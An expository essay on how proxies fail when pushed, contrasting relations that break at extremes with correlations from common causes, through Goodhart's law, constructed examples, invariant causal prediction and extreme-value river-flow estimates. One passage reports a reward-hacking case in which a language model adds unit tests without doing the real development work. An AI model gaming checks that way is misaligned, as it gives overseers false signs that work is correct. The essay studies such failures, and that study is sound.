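# Proxy failure from relations that change at extremes and from causal links that were never there

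## Two ways a proxy can fail when it is pushed

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of an outcome they care about, because they have seen the two move together. For example, a school that cares about learning tracks exam marks because they are easier to measure. Reading a proxy usually does little harm, but pushing it to improve the outcome can fail in two ways. The outcome may improve for a while and then level off or decline, or it may never improve because the proxy had no effect on it.

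A spring is a simple example of a relation that fails at extremes. In ordinary use, the spring's pull is proportional to how far it is stretched, F = kx, where x is the extension and k is the spring's stiffness. Stretching it further therefore gives more force. But a spring stretched far enough deforms, and its force no longer follows this formula.

A barometer's needle falls before a storm, but forcing the needle up will not prevent the storm. Atmospheric pressure moves the needle and also brings the weather, and pushing the needle, however gently, does not change the pressure.

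The philosopher James Woodward (2002) used both examples in *What Is a Mechanism?* to distinguish relations that people can use for control from those they can use only for prediction. Here, the goal is the outcome someone wants to improve, and a lever is a proxy that someone sets or pushes in the belief that this will change the goal. A regime breakdown occurs when the proxy does affect the goal, but the effect flattens, reverses or otherwise changes form beyond some value. A failure of mistaken causal structure occurs when someone believed that the proxy affected the goal and it does not. That mistake usually comes from a common cause, a third factor that drives both proxy and goal, as pressure drives both the needle and the storm.

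A proxy that has no effect on the goal can still be useful for selection, which means choosing among cases by their proxy values without changing those values. A skipper who sails only on days when the barometer reads high will meet fewer storms at sea. An intervention changes the proxy from outside and can affect the goal only through it. If the skipper forces the barometer's needle up and then sails, he will meet as many storms as if he had never looked at it.

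P(storm | low), the chance of a storm on days when someone observes a low reading, is higher than P(storm), the chance over all days. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do" for a value that someone sets from outside, and setting the reading low doesn't change the chance of a storm, so P(storm | do(low)) = P(storm). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that setting one of two joint effects breaks its link to the common cause, which was the only source of the dependence between the two effects.

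### What counts as an intervention

Some ways of moving the needle by hand would give the wrong answer about whether it affects the goal. *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) sets four conditions for a suitable intervention. The change in the proxy must come entirely from the intervention. The relation under test must imply that this change will alter the goal, since otherwise there is nothing to test. The intervention must affect the goal, if at all, only through the proxy. It must also not be correlated with other causes of the goal.

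His illustration is a drug trial. To find out whether a drug produces recovery, an experimenter gives it to some patients and withholds it from others. If the healthier patients end up in the treated group, the experimenter has broken the condition about correlation with other causes. If the patients learn which group they are in, the treated ones may become hopeful, and the hope may help them recover even when the drug is inert. That is a side route, a path by which the means of moving the proxy affects the goal without passing through the proxy. The condition that the intervention work only through the proxy rules out side routes but allows intermediate steps between the proxy and the goal. If the drug cures people by killing a bacterium, the bacterium's death is such a step and doesn't undermine the experiment.

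Side routes matter a good deal in practice because people can seldom change a proxy directly. They change it with a drug or policy that also has other effects.

An experimenter who sets the needle by free choice can still reach a false causal conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experimenter who observes the atmospheric pressure and then freely sets the needle to match it. Needle and storm stay correlated, so the experimenter could easily conclude that needles cause storms. Woodward proposed a cruder but better method: let a random number generator choose a high or a low reading, move the dial there and drive a nail through it. Over many repetitions, the correlation between reading and storm should disappear. A natural process that meets the four conditions is also an intervention, even if no human is involved, and scientists often call such a case a natural experiment.

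### How far a relation holds

Woodward calls a relation invariant if it would continue to hold while other things change. Its domain of invariance is the range of changes over which it holds. He separated changes in background conditions from changes in the related quantities. Only the second kind helps to tell causes from correlates, because almost any regularity survives some change in the background. For example, the statement that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes would have stayed true wherever Mars had been. But it would have become false if someone had put a penny in the pocket, since the penny would not have turned into a dime.

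For a relation to count as causal, then, it must survive at least some interventions on the quantities it relates. Woodward did not require it to survive all of them, because that would rule out nearly every cause outside fundamental physics, including many things that people control every day. The spring's force law fails at large extensions, and the law that friction is proportional to the force pressing two surfaces together fails when that force becomes very large or when someone greases the surface. Both relations are still causal on his account, because within their limits someone could use them to change one thing by changing another. The barometer's relation to the weather has no such range, since moving the needle doesn't change the weather at any setting.

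On Woodward's account, a relation that holds over only a small range of values can count as causal, as gravity does, but relations that pass this threshold differ in how widely they hold. He borrowed an example from the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1944 described a driver measuring how a car's top speed depends on the pressure on the gas pedal. On a flat, dry road the relation may be very accurate. A slope, a headwind or a change of fuel will upset it, and so will pressing hard enough to break the pedal. The engineering principles behind the engine still hold under nearly all of these changes, so they apply wherever the pedal relation does and well beyond. Similarly, the van der Waals equation holds where the ideal gas law does, and also in some conditions where the size of molecules and the attraction between them become important.

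A successful experiment on a proxy shows that pushing the proxy improves the goal over some range of values, but not how wide that range is. The tested range, meaning the proxy values at which people have tried interventions and measured the goal, can be much narrower than the range over which someone later wants to push. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general requirement that a proxy be validated under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide. A positive correlation in some reference population does not meet that requirement, because the policy with the highest expected proxy value may not be the one with the highest expected goal value.

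The link between invariance and causation also depends on what counts as an intervention. In *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright proved that, in linear deterministic systems, invariance identifies correct causal claims if an intervention replaces the laws that normally fix a quantity. If an intervention only changes values while the laws stay the same, equations linking joint effects of a common cause also remain true, so Cartwright had to replace invariance with the requirement that a causal claim correctly predict changes in the effect.

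### Goodhart's law and its four categories

People who work with targets and metrics usually discuss these failures as Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a regularity seen in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law's later history through Keith Hoskin, who reformulated it, and Marilyn Strathern, who popularized it. By then the law covered many different things.

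*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts proxy failures into four categories. In regressional failure, anyone who selects on an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it. In adversarial failure, another agent with different aims spoils the proxy. The other two categories are extremal failure, which is closest to the spring example, and causal failure, which is closest to the barometer example, though neither matches exactly.

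Extremal failure occurs when selection on the proxy leads into a region where the old relation no longer holds. It has two forms. For a change in regime, Manheim and Garrabrant gave this model, in which G is the goal, M the proxy and a the boundary:

G = M + x, where M ≤ a

G = M + y, where M > a

They left x and y undefined, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* notes that their work separates cases without fully formalising the problem. If x and y are fixed numbers, the goal jumps once at the boundary and then keeps rising one for one with the proxy, which is a fairly mild failure. For the goal to fall as the proxy rises, y has to depend on the proxy, M. Let the boundary a be 10, x be 0 and y be 20 − 2M. The goal equals the proxy up to 10 and equals 20 − M beyond that, so raising the proxy from 10 to 14 lowers the goal from 10 to 6. Observations from below the boundary all lie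 on a straight line and give no sign that the goal falls beyond it.

The other form, called model insufficiency, occurs when the same relationship holds at every value but the fitted model is too simple. Suppose the true relationship is G = M − 0.01M² and all observations lie between M = 0 and M = 5. In that range the squared term subtracts at most 0.25, so an analyst with noisy data might well settle for G = M. At M = 100, that model predicts 100, but the true value is 0.

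The two forms may feel the same to the person pushing, and regime breakdown includes both as long as the proxy really affects the goal. More or cleaner observations between 0 and 5 could in principle expose the squared term, but even perfect knowledge of the lower region wouldn't help where the regime changes, because a different process generates the values above the boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is wind speed, whose relation to height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer.

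Their extremal category is broader than regime breakdown in that it does not require the proxy to affect anything. It also includes instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits. The relation between measured wind speed and wind damage then changes at the top of the scale, even though the readings do not cause the damage.

### Causal failure, with and without a mistake

Extremal failure can happen to someone who only selects, but causal failure, in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, requires an intervention. They drew three diagrams of causal failure, each with a goal, a metric (their word for the proxy) and a third variable X, and shaded the node the regulator acts on.

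In one diagram, the regulator sets X, a shared cause of the goal and the metric. The paper's example is a pair of correlated tests. A teacher trains pupils in general test-taking, which helps with both, and afterwards the scores on one test are a poorer guide to the scores on the other. Both scores may have gone up, but general test-taking skill no longer links them as closely. In another diagram, X lies on the causal chain from goal to metric. Learning affects the answers on an exam paper, and the answers affect the mark, so a teacher who hands out the answers raises the mark without improving learning. In the remaining diagram, the regulator sets the metric itself, as when a teacher alters the grades after the exam or someone moves a barometer's needle by hand.

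In all of these diagrams, the proxy can fail even when the regulator is not wrong about anything. A teacher who alters grades knows that grades do not produce learning. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a sound model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many in one area that they change the wind there. Building the windmills broke the relation, even though the planner may have understood it correctly.

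Mistaken causal structure is therefore only part of the causal category, and it leads to a causal failure only when someone intervenes. Someone who wrongly thinks that barometer needles cause storms, but only uses the needle to choose sailing days, will do about as well as someone who knows better. He will have trouble only if he chooses among days with the same pressure, because the needle's remaining variation is unrelated to the weather.

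Some later writers use the term "causal Goodhart" more narrowly. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a paper on AI systems that score well without doing the intended task, defines it as a case in which proxy and objective share a common cause and optimising the proxy does not change that cause. Its example is a language model that adds unit tests, small automatic checks on a program, without the development work that normally makes tests a sign of correct code. This definition covers the barometer example but not the windmills. It also excludes cases in which the goal directly causes the proxy, though these are still mistakes about causal structure if someone thought the proxy caused the goal.

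The two failures call for different responses, even though one could argue that a barometer is just a spring with no range over which the relation holds. Someone who has overstretched a spring can get most of the force they wanted by pulling a fresh one less hard. Pushing a barometer needle less hard doesn't help, because the needle has no effect on the weather, so the person has to look for something that does.

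## A constructed example in which three explanations fit the same records

Someone who has only past records of a proxy and a goal often cannot tell whether the proxy is like the spring or like the barometer. Three imaginary worlds show why. In each, the proxy M might be a marker in people's blood, and the goal G a health score on which higher is better. M follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 5 and variance 1, so nearly all its values lie between 2 and 8.

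In world A, M is a lever that works at every value:

G = M + noise with variance 1

Noise here means random variation that averages zero and is unrelated to the other quantities. World B is the same up to M = 8. Above 8, the mean of G falls by 3 for every further unit of M:

mean of G = 8 − 3(M − 8), where M > 8

World B is therefore a case of regime breakdown. World C is a case of mistaken causal structure for anyone who takes M to be a lever. M has no effect on G there, and a common cause U, perhaps general fitness, drives both. U is normal with mean 5 and variance 0.8, and

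M = U + noise with variance 0.2

G = 1.25U − 1.25 + noise with variance 0.75

### What more records would reveal

Worlds A and C produce records with exactly the same statistical pattern. In world A, G has mean 5 and variance 1 + 1 = 2. Its covariance with M, which measures how far the two move together, is 1. In world C, M has variance 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. G has mean 1.25 × 5 − 1.25 = 5 and variance 1.25² × 0.8 + 0.75 = 2, and the covariance, which comes entirely from U, is 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. M and G are jointly normal in both worlds, so their means, variances and covariance determine everything about how they vary together. Even a million records of M and G would not distinguish A from C. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, point out more generally that data from a single observational distribution usually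 can't distinguish causes from variables that are only correlated with the outcome.

Extra assumptions can sometimes distinguish between the explanations. According to *Extreme proxies for causal identification* (2026), extreme values can help isolate a real effect if they arose in the supposed cause while the hidden common cause stayed ordinary. World C doesn't meet that condition, because people with M = 9 there have an average U of 8.2, more than three standard deviations above U's mean.

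A sample of 200 records will usually not show the difference between worlds A and B. The chance that a single value of M exceeds 8 is 0.00135, or about 1 in 740, so the chance that none of 200 values does is (1 − 0.00135)²⁰⁰, or about 76%. Even a record with M above 8 would probably do little to distinguish the two worlds, since such values lie on average only 0.28 above the boundary. At that point G averages about 1.1 less than it would in world A, which is roughly the size of the ordinary noise. An analyst would need about 2,200 records for a 95% chance of seeing at least one value above 8.

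### Setting M and choosing by M

The worlds come apart when someone sets M. In world C, setting M leaves U where it was, so G still averages 5.

| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean G over all records | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean G in records with M = 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Mean G when someone sets M to 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Mean G when someone sets M to 9 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean G when someone sets M to 12 | 12 | −4 | 5 |

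Someone who extended the straight line from the records would expect setting M to 12 to give a G of 12. In world C, setting M to 12 doesn't change G, and in world B it lowers G from 5 to −4. Pushing a proxy too far can therefore do more harm when it affects the goal than when it has no effect. In world B, raising M leaves G higher than it would have been without intervention as long as M stays below 9. At M = 9 there is no net gain, and beyond that G is lower.

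Suppose someone instead selects, from the existing records, only the people whose M is already 7. In world C, 80% of the variation in M comes from U, so these people have an average U of 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 6.6, and their G averages 1.25 × 6.6 − 1.25 = 7. This is the same result as in A and B, even though M has no effect in world C. Manheim and Garrabrant call this structure an "ignored shared cause" and accept that the proxy remains valid as long as the shared cause is free to vary.

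World B is more dangerous than world C for selection. People with M = 10 have an average G of 10 in world C, but only 2 in world B.

### A small randomised test

Suppose investigators randomly assign people to have M set at 5 or 6, using a method that meets Woodward's conditions for an intervention. In worlds A and B, the group at 6 averages one unit higher on G than the group at 5, while in world C both groups have the same average.

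About 32 people in each group are enough to separate world C from worlds A and B. In world C the variance of G within each group is 2, so the difference between the groups has a standard error of √(2/32 + 2/32), or about 0.35. A 95% confidence interval then extends about 0.7 on either side of the estimate and has roughly an 80% chance of excluding the difference of 1 that A and B would produce. In worlds A and B, fixing M removes the part of G's variation that came from M, so the standard error falls to 0.25 and the interval excludes zero about 98% of the time.

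This trial could not separate A from B however many people it included, because the two worlds share the same equation at 5 and at 6. A larger trial would only measure the same slope more precisely. Someone has to set M above 8 to find the difference, and at M = 9 the gap between A and B (9 against 5) is large enough to detect with a handful of people. Rabel, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems*, state the general rule that nobody can infer how a mechanism behaves outside the observed values without prior knowledge about how to extrapolate. Methods for estimating effects at extremes have to supply that knowledge as an assumption.

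A trial at high settings alone has the opposite weakness. In a milder version of world B, G levels off at 8 instead of falling. A trial comparing M = 10 with M = 12 would then find no difference, because G averages 8 in both groups. It would also find no difference in world C, where G averages 5 in both groups, so a flat result fits both a plateau and no link. The level of G, 8 or 5, would settle the question if the investigators knew what the participants would have averaged without any push. The records may not supply that average, because people who join a trial often differ from the people in the records.

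Adding one ordinary setting does not always help. In the original world B, the groups held at M = 5 and M = 9 both have an average G of 5, just as in world C, because the gain up to 8 and the loss after it cancel. The variance of G among the people held at 5 would still give a clue, since it is 1 in world B and 2 in world C. A third group at M = 7 would be a more direct check, since its mean G is 7 in world B and 5 in world C.

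Rabel and colleagues give a more natural example of a real effect that is invisible in part of its range. An outcome depends on temperature, but only above freezing. Summer records show this dependence, but winter records, in which the temperature never rises above zero, do not. The researchers distinguish two causal diagrams for winter. The "descriptive" diagram omits the arrow from temperature to the outcome because the winter records show no dependence. The "physical" diagram keeps the arrow because the mechanism has not changed, and temperature would affect the outcome again if it rose above freezing. Someone who warms a greenhouse from −10 to −5 degrees, sees no effect and concludes that temperature doesn't matter has mistaken the descriptive diagram for the physical one.

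### Comparing the relation across environments

Often researchers can't run even a small trial. They can't randomly assign infant mortality rates to countries, for example. Differences between places or periods can then partly substitute for an experiment, because a correct causal account has to fit all of them. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017) describe how earlier researchers applied this reasoning to the fall in Iran's birth rate. One theory credited economic growth, which took off in 1955, and another credited new ideas about family life, which spread mostly from 1967. Fertility was already falling measurably in 1959, too early for the new ideas to explain the start of the decline.

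Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction. It needs data from several environments, meaning groups of observations made under different conditions. The conditions may change almost anything except how the goal responds to its direct causes. The analyst then takes these steps:

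1. List every possible set of candidate causes, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the relation between the set and the goal is the same in all environments. A quick version fits one line to all the data and checks whether the errors around it have the same mean and variance everywhere.
3. Discard the sets whose relation changes.
4. Report only the variables that belong to every remaining set.

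The last step protects against false claims. If each test has a 5% error rate, the true set of direct causes survives with a probability of at least 95%. When it survives, any variable common to all the surviving sets must belong to it. This step also means that the procedure often returns nothing. With only one environment, the empty set passes automatically, so the procedure identifies no causes. That is the right answer for someone whose only records come from A or C. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) adds that the answer can still be too cautious with several environments if they don't disturb enough of the relevant mechanisms.

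To see how the procedure is supposed to work in the three worlds, suppose a second town has a diet that raises M by one unit and does nothing else. In world A, the average of G rises to 6, so the empty set fails. The records of both towns still lie around the line G = M, so the set containing M survives and the procedure correctly reports M. In world C, G still averages 5, so the empty set survives and the procedure correctly reports no cause. The set containing M fails because people in the second town average one unit less on G than people with the same M in the first town.

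Peters and colleagues compared the method with several others in 100 simulated scenarios, with 1,000 data sets for each. It kept the rate of false claims at or below the intended 5%, while the other methods' rates reached 40% and more. It was the best at finding the complete set of causes in only 23 scenarios, compared with 54 for a rival method that doesn't guarantee a limit on false claims. The simulated data met the method's assumptions, including linear effects and no hidden causes, so the results are little evidence of how often it makes false claims when those assumptions fail.

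Heinze-Deml and colleagues extended the method to nonlinear relations and tried it on United Nations data, with a country's fertility rate as the outcome. Their nine candidate causes included infant mortality, under-five mortality, GDP per capita and the share of people living in towns. They used six continents as the environments, which meant assuming that a country's continent affects its fertility only through the candidate causes.

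Three sets of variables survived. One contained only under-five mortality, another contained infant mortality, imports and urban population, and the third contained infant mortality, education spending, exports and GDP per capita. No variable belongs to all three, so the method found no cause under its strict rule, largely because the two mortality rates are so closely correlated that either can replace the other. Heinze-Deml and colleagues also looked for the smallest groups of variables that include at least one member of every surviving set. One of the seven such groups was the pair of mortality rates. If the assumptions hold, at least one of the two is very probably a direct cause of fertility, but the data don't show which.

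That is still of some use to someone looking for a way to change fertility. When Heinze-Deml and colleagues varied only one of the rates, the surviving models gave conflicting predictions about whether fertility would change. When they varied both together, all of the models predicted that fertility would rise and fall with child mortality. They also left out one continent at a time and predicted how fertility in its countries had changed between 1973 and 2008. Their intervals were meant to contain the true change at least 80% of the time and did so 88% of the time, compared with 61% for a standard prediction method that used all nine variables. The relation therefore seems to carry over to continents left out of the analysis. But nobody had set child mortality in those countries, and Heinze-Deml and colleagues concede that the assumption of no missing causes is open to debate.

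### When no set of causes stays stable

Sometimes every set fails the test, including the empty one, and this can happen for very different reasons.

Suppose the second town in world B has an average M of 8. The same bent relation holds in both towns, but an analyst who fits straight lines finds a slope of about +1 in the first town and about −1 in the second, so the set containing M fails. G also has a different average in the second town, so the empty set fails too. In world C, suppose the second town's people are fitter, so that U averages 6 instead of 5. Their records lie around the line G = M + 0.25. With several hundred records from each town, an analyst who has not measured U would reject both the set containing M and the empty set. The curved effect in world B and the hidden common cause in world C therefore produce the same result.

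In world C, with only 100 people from each town, the tests would usually miss a shift of 0.25 in the line but would easily detect the rise of 1.25 in the average of G. Only the set containing M would survive, so the procedure would report M as a cause, which is worse than an empty answer. This doesn't contradict the procedure's guarantee, because Peters and colleagues require that the differences between environments not affect hidden common causes. The analyst can't check this requirement from records of M and G.

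*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* describes a related method with a similar limit. Suppose the second town differs only in that M's own noise has one more unit of variance. M's variance rises from 1 to 2 in every case. Its covariance with G rises from 1 to 2 in world A and stays at 1 in world C. Dividing the change in covariance by the change in variance gives the true effect of M, which is 1 in world A and 0 in world C. U's influence cancels out because it is the same in both towns. If U's influence or M's effect differs between towns, the subtraction leaves extra terms. A bend causes the same problem, because the slope then depends on where a town's values of M lie.

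Heinze-Deml and colleagues give two examples of what a linear test can do with curved effects. In the milder one, the direct causes of the outcome fail the test because their effects are curved, and an earlier cause that acts through them passes. Someone who pushed that earlier cause would still change the outcome. In the other example, X causes Y, and both of them affect Z:

Y = X + 0.5X² + noise

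Z = 0.5X² − X + Y + noise

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = X² plus the two noise terms. An analyst restricted to straight lines can then use half of Z in place of the missing squared term. The sum X + 0.5Z predicts Y equally well in every environment, and X and Z together form the only set that passes. The procedure therefore reports Z as a cause of Y, when Y is a cause of Z. Someone whose goal was Y would push Z without changing Y. Assuming the wrong shape for one relation has led to an error about causal structure, although the example needs finely tuned equations.

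The quick version of the test can also accept the wrong set. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, X causes Y, and Z is only a noisy copy of X. The slope of Y on Z is 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. A single line fitted to all the data has a slope of 0.5, and its errors happen to have the same distribution in both environments. The test therefore accepts both the set containing Z and the set containing X. These sets share no variables, so the procedure misses the true cause. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by comparing the slopes directly.

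Heinze-Deml and colleagues suggest trying nonlinear models when all linear models fail, with a correction for testing twice. This would often work in the examples above. World B's bent curve is the same in both towns, so a test that allows bends would accept M. World C's towns have different averages of G at the same value of M, so no single curve fits both, and the test would still reject M.

But this works only where the towns' values of M overlap. Suppose that U averages 13 in the second town of world C. Nearly all of that town's values of M then lie between 10 and 16, with G close to M + 2, while the first town's values of M lie between 2 and 8. A curve that follows G = M at low values and G = M + 2 at high ones fits both towns, so M looks like a real cause of G, with a slight upward bend in the relation. Peters and colleagues define stability only at values that occur in more than one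 environment, so there is almost nothing to compare here. Heinze-Deml and colleagues note that even with good overlap, any useful test of this kind requires assumptions about the shape of the relation.

### Whether the two failures are one

One could object that a bend and a missing cause are the same thing, since they can look so alike. In world B, let R be 1 when M is above 8 and 0 otherwise. Then G = M + noise when R = 0, and G = 32 − 3M + noise when R = 1. The analyst who drew a straight line left R out. Any bend can be redrawn this way, which makes every regime breakdown an error about which variables belong in the causal diagram. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) supports the redrawing to some extent. When the system's own variables determine the regime, it treats finding a regime change as, in effect, finding structure in the shape of a mechanism.

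The redrawing also works in the other direction. One could describe World C as a change of regime, because M and G have one relation when people leave M alone and another when somebody sets M. Manheim and Garrabrant partly concede this. They write that mistakes about a causal connection can come from a change in regime, and that if someone selects only cases with the same value of an ignored shared cause, the failure "resembles extremal Goodhart". If the model ignores a further cause of the goal or the proxy, they count that as a regime change when the cause has a nonlinear effect.

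Changing the labels doesn't change what happens when someone sets M to 6. In world B, the extra variable R is downstream of the proxy M, so setting M to 6 makes R equal to 0, and G averages 6. In world C, the extra variable U is upstream of M, so setting M to 6 leaves U unchanged, and G averages 5. The randomised test with 32 people in each group therefore gives different results in the two worlds.

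This reply holds, but only within some limits.

The settings have to fall within the range where the records showed the relation. Warming a greenhouse that stays below freezing doesn't change the outcome, even though temperature is a real cause, so "moderate" can't just mean small or cautious.

The result may also fall between the two cases. Suppose that M has a real effect of 0.4 per unit and that U supplies the rest of the slope:

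G = 0.4M + 0.75U − 0.75 + noise with variance 0.91

With U and M as in world C, this produces the same records as worlds A and C. Setting M to 6 gives an average G of 5.4. Changing M does change G, but by less than the records suggest, and the effect could still reverse at some higher value of M, so one proxy can suffer from both failures at once. A trial at moderate settings measures the size of an effect.

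The objection is hardest to answer when the missing variable is a common cause that produces the bend. Suppose that a hidden bodily condition sets everyone's natural level of M. When the condition pushes M above 8, it also damages health, lowering G by 4 for each unit above 8. M itself raises G by one per unit at every value. The records match those of world B exactly, including the fall beyond 8, and so do the results of setting M to 5 or 6. The results of the moderate trial therefore fit both a bend in M's effect and a missing common cause here. But setting M to 12 in people whose natural level is around 5 gives an average G of about 12, whereas in world B it gives −4. A fall in G at the highest recorded values of M therefore does not show that pushing the proxy that far would do harm, and only an intervention above 8 would settle the question.

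## Rainfall and river flow beyond the recorded range

Rain raises river flow, but how much it would do so on days wetter than any on record is uncertain. Dry ground soaks up much of a light rain, but in a severe storm a larger share of the water runs straight into the river, so each extra millimetre of rain may add more flow. In this example, rainfall is the proxy and river flow is the goal, although nobody can control the rain and people living on the banks would want less flow.

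On 6 June 2002, a weather station near Zurich recorded 111 mm of rain, its highest daily total, and the river Reuss nearly burst its banks. Bodik (2024), in *Extreme Treatment Effect*, asked how much higher the river would have run after 120 mm.

### A straight line through the wettest days

Bodik used summer records from 1930 to 2014. He paired each day's rain with the next day's flow, because rainwater takes time to reach the river. To control for common causes, he adjusted for the rain of the previous seven days and for temperature, humidity, air pressure and evaporation on the day before the rain. His method then runs as follows:

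1. Estimate a high rainfall threshold for each day, given the weather beforehand. It might be the level that rain exceeds on only 5% of days with such weather. Keep only the days above their own thresholds.
2. Describe the rainfall above the threshold with a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for the sizes of extremes. Its three parameters (threshold, scale and shape) replace the whole list of weather measurements.
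3. Fit a straight line for flow against rainfall on the days kept, letting its height and slope depend on those parameters.
4. Average the lines over the weather conditions in the records, and extend the result to 120 mm.

Bodik's method varies the threshold with conditions because a single cut-off can select an unrepresentative group. In his illustration, three quarters of the people are men, who tend to receive more of a treatment than women. Each unit of treatment raises the outcome by 1 in men and by 2 in women, so the average effect is 1.25. A single high cut-off would leave mostly men and pull the estimate towards 1. The method's estimates averaged 1.26 across 100 simulated data sets of 500 people each.

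The method assumes that rainfall extremes follow the standard distribution and that very heavy rain can fall under any of the recorded conditions. Bodik considers both assumptions minor. The method also assumes that no hidden common cause distorts the relation at extreme rainfall, and that flow rises linearly with rainfall there. Bodik calls linearity a strong assumption, but nobody can estimate the flow at 120 mm without assuming some shape for the relation.

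He applied the method at five stations along the river. The slopes below give the extra flow, in cubic metres per second, for each extra millimetre of rain.

| River station | Slope from an ordinary regression | Slope at extreme rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 ± 0.10 | 3.04 ± 0.95 |
| 2 | 2.28 ± 0.10 | 2.61 ± 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.44 ± 0.02 | 1.62 ± 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 0.99 ± 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.38 ± 0.01 | 0.36 ± 0.13 |

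At station 3, nine more millimetres of rain, at 1.62 m³/s each, would add about 14.5 m³/s to the flow, which is more than the median flow there of 11.2 m³/s. With the margin of error, the increase is between about 11 and 18 m³/s. Bodik could not say whether the river would have overflowed, because he had no data on the shape of the banks and only daily averages of the flow.

The ordinary slope of 1.44 would have given 13 m³/s, so the steepening adds less than 2 m³/s to the estimate. Bodik concludes that rain has a larger effect at extremes. The extreme slope is higher at four of the five stations, but its interval contains the ordinary slope at every station. The agreement between stations adds little evidence, since all five estimates use rain measured at the same weather station. Saturated ground is still a good physical reason to expect some steepening, but these data don't establish it.

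The intervals also reflect only sampling error, not the possibility that the line has the wrong shape. Bodik writes that nobody can quantify this second error without data from the extreme region, but one of his simulations shows how large it can be. The outcome rises with the treatment up to a turning point and then falls, with a true slope of about −0.8. When the turning point was low enough that many cases lay beyond it, the method estimated −0.75. When it lay beyond nearly all the data, the estimate was +0.63, and repeated simulations varied by only about 0.13 around this wrong value. Heavier tails, meaning more frequent extreme values, put more cases beyond the same turning point and brought the estimate back to −0.70.

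### When a hidden cause is extreme too

Bodik also tested the method on a case where he knew the answer. If someone pours extra water into the river at one station, the same amount should arrive at the next, so the true slope between stations is 1. His estimates for four pairs were 1.03, 1.17, 1.21 and 0.78. The margin around 1.21 was 0.19, which excludes the true value of 1. Bodik attributes this error to an unmeasured common cause, melting ice on a mountain between the two stations.

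A simulation with a hidden common cause gives clearer evidence of the problem. The treatment had no effect at high values, but the method estimated an effect there of about 0.5 when the hidden cause had a strength of 1, and 0.96 when it had a strength of 5. Larger samples reduced the uncertainty around these estimates without correcting them. An error of 0.5 is large when the true effect is zero, although Bodik says that a hidden cause does not bias the estimate unless it is very strong.

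In the simulation, the hidden cause helps to produce the extreme treatments, so it tends to be extreme in the same cases and its contribution to the outcome grows along with the treatment. He had reasoned that a hidden cause that simply adds to the outcome becomes unimportant next to the growing effect of an extreme treatment, which would be right if the hidden cause stayed at an ordinary level.

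### Bounds from slopes already seen

A more cautious approach gives a range for the unseen part of the curve instead of a single line. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, assume that the steepest and shallowest slopes of the whole curve occur within the data. Under that assumption, the curve's slope beyond the last observed point must stay between those two values.

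Suppose that records cover rainfall from 0 to 100 mm and that flow in this range follows

flow = 10 + 0.5x + 0.0075x²

where x is the rainfall in millimetres. The slope is 0.5 at x = 0 and climbs to 2 at x = 100, where the flow is 135. The bounds at 120 mm are

lower bound = 135 + 0.5 × 20 = 145

upper bound = 135 + 2 × 20 = 175

Pfister and Bühlmann show that predicting the midpoint, here 160, gives the smallest worst-case squared error. They also propose a score for how much a prediction depends on extrapolation, calculated as the width of the range divided by the typical size of the noise. They advise caution when the score is above 1. With noise of 15, the score here is 30/15 = 2.

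But if the formula continues to hold, the flow at 120 mm is 178, which is above the upper bound. The slope was still increasing at the top of the recorded range, and the assumption requires it to stop increasing there. This fits poorly with rain falling on ground that is becoming saturated. Pfister and Bühlmann also give a version that limits the curvature instead of the slope. The curvature in this example is constant across the recorded range, so both bounds become 178.

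Any version fails when something new happens beyond the data, such as a dam giving way at 110 mm. The bounds can be narrowest when the records end just before a break. In world B of the constructed example, every slope below M = 8 is 1. If the records end there, both bounds at M = 12 are 12 and the score is zero, but the true average is −4.

The bounds are still an improvement on a line chosen because it fits well. Pfister and Bühlmann fitted straight lines to data from a straight relation and from a curved one. The typical errors were 0.31 and 0.30, so the fit did not show that only the first line would predict well outside the data. The bounds, however, were narrow for the straight relation and wide for the curved one.

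The bounds do not explain why the two quantities move together. Pfister and Bühlmann state that a causal interpretation requires the same causal assumptions outside the range of the data as within it. If a hidden common cause produces the recorded slopes, the bounds extend a relation that would not hold if someone set the proxy directly.

### Using extremes to remove a common cause

A storm that covers a whole river basin raises the flow at an upstream station and also fills the side streams that join the river further down. A regression of downstream flow on upstream flow then credits the upstream water with all of the increase. *Extreme proxies for causal identification*, by Bodik and Nikolaj Thams, describes a way of removing such a common cause without measuring it directly. Write the outcome as

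Y = βT + R

where T is the proxy, β is its effect per unit and R is everything else that affects the outcome, including the hidden cause. Dividing by T gives

Y/T = β + R/T

If T is very large and R is ordinary, the last term is close to zero. With β = 1 and R = 10, the ratio is 1.5 at T = 20 but 1.01 at T = 1,000. If the storm that raised T to 1,000 also raised R to 500, the ratio is still 1.5.

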